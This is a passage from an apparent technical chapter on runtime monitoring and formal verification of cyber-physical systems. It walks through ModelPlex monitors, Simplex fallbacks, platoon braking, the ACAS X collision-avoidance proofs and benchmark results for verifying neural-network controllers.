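A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the system still satisfies the assumptions of its proof. A monitor that checks only for collisions detects them too late to prevent them. Checking only the inductive invariant is also not enough, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the system safe.

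ModelPlex derives the right condition from the verified model. Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. The controller chooses a net inflow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε and chooses again within ε seconds. The convoy follower chooses its speed by a similar rule. The method has five steps:

1. The engineer proves that every run of the model is safe, which here means that the level stays between 0 and m.
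2. ModelPlex writes a second formula about two successive measurements. The formula is true if at least one run of the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones, which carry a plus sign (x⁺, f⁺, t⁺). The logic writes this as ⟨α⟩p, meaning that p holds after *some* run of α, whereas the safety proof uses [α]p.
3. KeYmaera X removes the program from this formula piece by piece. It replaces the loop with a single cycle, each test with its condition and the differential equation with its solution.
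4. Only arithmetic remains. The prover discards whatever is always true, and the rest is the monitor.
5. In every control cycle, the vehicle puts its measurements into the monitor and starts a fallback action if the result is false.

For the tank, the monitor consists of these conditions:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, which checks the controller's decision;
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, which checks the physics;
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, which checks the timing;
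- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0, because a tank cannot hold less than no water.

Suppose m is 1, ε is 2 seconds and the level is 0.4. The controller may choose an inflow of up to 0.3. If it chooses 0.2, the level should be 0.8 two seconds later. A reading of 0.9 means water is entering in a way the model doesn't include, so the monitor fires even though the tank has not overflowed.

The prover carries out every step of the derivation, so the monitor comes with a correctness proof. If the system started in a permitted state and the monitor has held in every cycle since, the system is in a safe state now.

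No real sensor gives readings that satisfy x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so this monitor would raise an alarm almost all the time. The engineer has to add the expected errors to the model and prove it safe again. If the level reading can be wrong by 0.05, the largest permitted inflow at a reading of 0.4 falls from 0.3 to 0.275, but the monitor then accepts any reading that an error of this size could explain. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) develops this method for sensor errors and for actuators that do not do exactly what the controller commands, as when a wheel slips. No sensor measures the slip, so the monitor has to infer it from changes in other measurements.

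ModelPlex can derive small monitors. The one that checks the highway cruise controller's decisions has 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, while a monitor for the whole model, produced by an older prover, has 1,111. Mitsch and Platzer ran their monitors only in a simulation of the water tank, so their results don't show how often the cruise-control monitor would fire on a road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

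The monitor is a formula that someone has to turn into code. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a project that includes VeriPhy, a tool that produces verified executable controllers from verified models. This ensures that the machine code matches the formula, but the formula may still not match what happens on the road.

### What is guaranteed when a monitor fires

ModelPlex can derive three kinds of monitor, and the guarantee depends on which one fires.

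A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the brakes or the throttle. A forbidden command has had no physical effect yet, so the vehicle can discard it and use the fallback's command instead. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper proves that this preserves the inductive invariant, so the safety proof still holds.

A model monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones, so it detects a deviation only after it has happened. The 2018 paper proves that a fallback keeps the system safe if it takes over at the *start* of the deviation. In practice, the deviation may have lasted a whole control cycle by the time the monitor detects it.

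A prediction monitor covers that cycle. The engineer states how far the real motion may differ from the model, and the monitor checks that no deviation within this limit can break the invariant before the next decision. If this check fails, the fallback takes over while the vehicle is still safe. No method can guarantee safety without a limit on the deviation, because the deviation could exceed any safety margin.

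In the tank simulation, the controller commanded too much inflow after 4 seconds. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained some water. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the simulation added an inflow of 0.05 that the model did not contain. The controller's commands were all permitted, so only the model monitor could detect the extra inflow, which it did at the next reading. The fallback still prevented an overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

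The car in the earlier wall example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the fallback starts one control cycle of 0.1 seconds too late, only 38 metres are left and the car hits the wall at 4.5 metres per second. If the real acceleration can exceed the commanded one by 0.5 metres per second squared during a cycle, a prediction monitor lets the car hold its speed only when at least 42.2 metres remain. That distance is enough for 0.1 seconds of unwanted acceleration followed by a full stop.

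This margin still relies on the fallback's brakes. A monitor can compare the model only with behaviour that occurs, so it cannot detect weak brakes in a car that never brakes hard. The worn tyres from the start of this section could pass every check for months, until the car has to brake in an emergency. The engineer has to obtain the braking limit another way, such as from regular brake tests or an estimate of how slippery the road is.

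### A simple controller behind a complex one

The same division of work underlies the Simplex architecture from the 1990s. An unverified complex controller normally drives, and a simple verified one takes over when necessary. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex differs from Simplex because its monitors come with proofs and check the vehicle's physical behaviour as well as its control decisions.

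Mitsch and Platzer's theorems concern one controller and its surroundings. In a platoon, the surroundings include other cars, each with its own fallback, so "brake as hard as possible" is a questionable fallback. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared when its monitor fires, while the gap behind it was calculated for braking of at most 6. At 30 metres per second, the highway rule requires a gap of 29.7 metres for the harder braking, but the car behind has kept only 10.9. The fallback then causes a collision behind the first car while protecting it from whatever is in front.

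Fallbacks can also trigger one another. If the third car brakes because of a faulty sensor, the fourth may take readings that its model does not allow, and brake too. Under the highway rule, this chain is safe as long as no car exceeds the assumed limit. At the San Diego spacing of 6.5 metres, cars with equal brakes have about 0.22 seconds to react. Each car would therefore have to announce its fallback by radio as soon as the fallback begins, but this does not help if a radio failure caused it.

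The fallback therefore has to be part of the contract between neighbours. The leader in the earlier contract example guaranteed a speed of at least 20 metres per second, and any fallback that stops the car breaks this guarantee. The follower's proof has to allow for the leader switching to its fallback at any moment, which usually requires a longer gap.

### ACAS X: comparing a real system with a proved rule

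Engineers can also compare an unverified system with a verified rule before deploying the system. Researchers did this for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises pilots to change or limit their vertical speed, with instructions such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and "do not climb". The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

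The core of ACAS X is a table that scores each possible instruction. An optimisation program computed the scores from the probable movements of the aircraft. The table divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out where each instruction is safe, then compared the result with the table.

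The safe region for "climb at 1,500" follows from the slowest climb that obeys the instruction. In that climb, the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, and then holds that rate. Any pilot who obeys flies at or above this path, so the other aircraft is safe if it always stays more than 100 feet below the path or more than 500 feet to the side.

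Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same altitude, and one is instructed to climb. If its pilot reacts at once, it is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. But the model allows the pilot 5 seconds to react, and in that time the aircraft may accelerate downward at a third of gravity. In the worst case, it takes about 30 seconds to get 100 feet above the other aircraft. The instruction is provably safe only if the aircraft are at least that many seconds from meeting.

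Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that no near-collision can occur if every instruction lies in its safe region. The proof covers any number of successive instructions and any pilot who obeys them. They described each region in two ways and proved the descriptions equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, which suits the proof, and the second is a list of inequalities that a program can check quickly against the table.

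The program then compared the instruction at each of the table's grid points with the instructions proved safe there. It confirmed that parts of the table are safe and found counterexamples, situations where following the table could lead to a near-collision. The researchers were working with the ACAS X developers and reported the counterexamples to them.

A counterexample of this kind does not show that the aircraft would come too close. In some encounters the aircraft are already so close that no instruction can help. In others, ACAS X would give a better instruction a few seconds later, but the 2015 analysis rejects any instruction that is not safe to follow forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added regions for instructions that the system can still correct in time. These regions matter most for preventive instructions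 such as "do not climb", and they revealed further unexpected behaviour in ACAS X.

The proof assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also assumes that neither aircraft turns and that only one changes its vertical speed, so it does not cover encounters in which both aircraft react. The comparison leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes to its scores in flight, for example near the ground. The 2021 paper removes one of these restrictions by treating the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own decisions.

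*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives safe regions automatically from an aircraft's path. The manually derived regions in the ACAS X proof do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them each time the developers change it.

### Neural networks as controllers

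A neural network that controls a car is, like the ACAS X table, the product of an optimisation and contains no rules that a person could read. One way to verify it is to include it in the reachable-set computation. At each control step, the tool does the following:

1. It takes the set of states the vehicle may be in.
2. It encloses every output the network can produce for those states.
3. It computes where the vehicle can go under these commands until the next control step, and starts again from the result.

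Checking a neural network in a control loop is harder than checking the network alone, which is the subject of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In the loop, an error in one enclosure enlarges the next set of states, which makes the next enclosure looser.

The enclosure also has to record how the output depends on the state. Suppose a network returns u = −x, the next state is x + 0.5u, and x lies between −1 and 1. The next state is then 0.5x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that keeps only the range of u, from −1 to 1, computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps it allows values up to 58, while the true values are below 0.001. The tools in the ARCH competition avoid this by bounding the output with linear or polynomial functions of the state.

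Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report on five tools and 12 models in the neural-network part of the 2025 competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report on four of the same tools and the same 12 models a year later. The 2026 tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties as in 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. These are some of the 2026 times in seconds for successful proofs:

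| Model | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Car driving to a target | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | no result |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved | no result |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | not proved | no result |
| Same robot, robust training | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
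| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | not proved | no result | not proved | no result |

The two robot networks are the same size, but CORA took 180 times as long on the first. The second was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. Training can therefore matter more for verification than network size.

All the networks are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests three of these models using networks with half, the same and twice the original number of neurons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new verifier on nine of the models, but first replaces their continuous motion with fixed time steps, so its results do not cover the motion between steps.

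The cruise-control result is limited evidence, despite its short times, because the check covers neither an emergency stop nor the short gaps in a platoon. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and slows at only about 2 metres per second squared. When the check ends after 5 seconds, the lead car is still driving at about 23 metres per second.

In immrax's version of the models, the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved. Both results are correct because the tools analysed different systems. The other tools' result is the relevant one because a real controller works at intervals.

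Another model replaces the ACAS X table with nine networks of five layers and 20 neurons each. The aircraft is descending towards another 129 to 133 feet below it and must stay more than 100 feet above that aircraft for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it does when descending at 19.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. At 22.5, the result depended on how strongly the pilot responded.

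No network could have prevented these violations. Starting 129 feet away vertically and closing at 25.5 feet per second, the aircraft comes within 100 feet even if it immediately accelerates upward at a third of gravity, the most the model allows. The violations are also not near-collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten seconds end.

### Leaving the network unverified

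The alternative is to use the network as the complex controller and check its commands with a monitor. The cruise-control monitor has 78 operators regardless of the network's size. The safety proof covers the model, the monitor and the fallback, so the designers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

The proof does not cover how well the car drives, and a poor network may trigger the fallback every few seconds. Closed-loop verification can prove that a network reaches its target, as it did for the car in the table, whereas a monitor can only keep the network from causing harm. An engineer who has a small network and a precise model may want to use both methods.

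### Learned perception

In both approaches, the controller receives positions and speeds as numbers. In the competition models, the network receives the vehicle's true state. The traffic model that Geretti and colleagues use in the nonlinear competition includes measurement errors, but its position errors are at most 2 millimetres. A network that estimates distances from camera images has no such error bound, and it can miss a vehicle completely. Sasaki and colleagues note that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it.

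A monitor gives only partial protection because it relies on the same estimates. A model monitor raises an alarm if the estimated gap jumps from 30 metres to 60 within a tenth of a second, because no car could move that way. But if the network always reports 30 metres when the gap is 20, the readings are consistent with one another and the monitor does not detect the error. Radar can expose such an error if it does not fail in the same situations as the camera.

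Verifying the perception network itself would require a precise statement of what it should do. An engineer can write "the gap stays above 5 metres" for a controller, but a statement for the network would have to begin "for every image that shows a car 20 metres ahead". Nobody has a formula that describes all such images in rain, glare and darkness.
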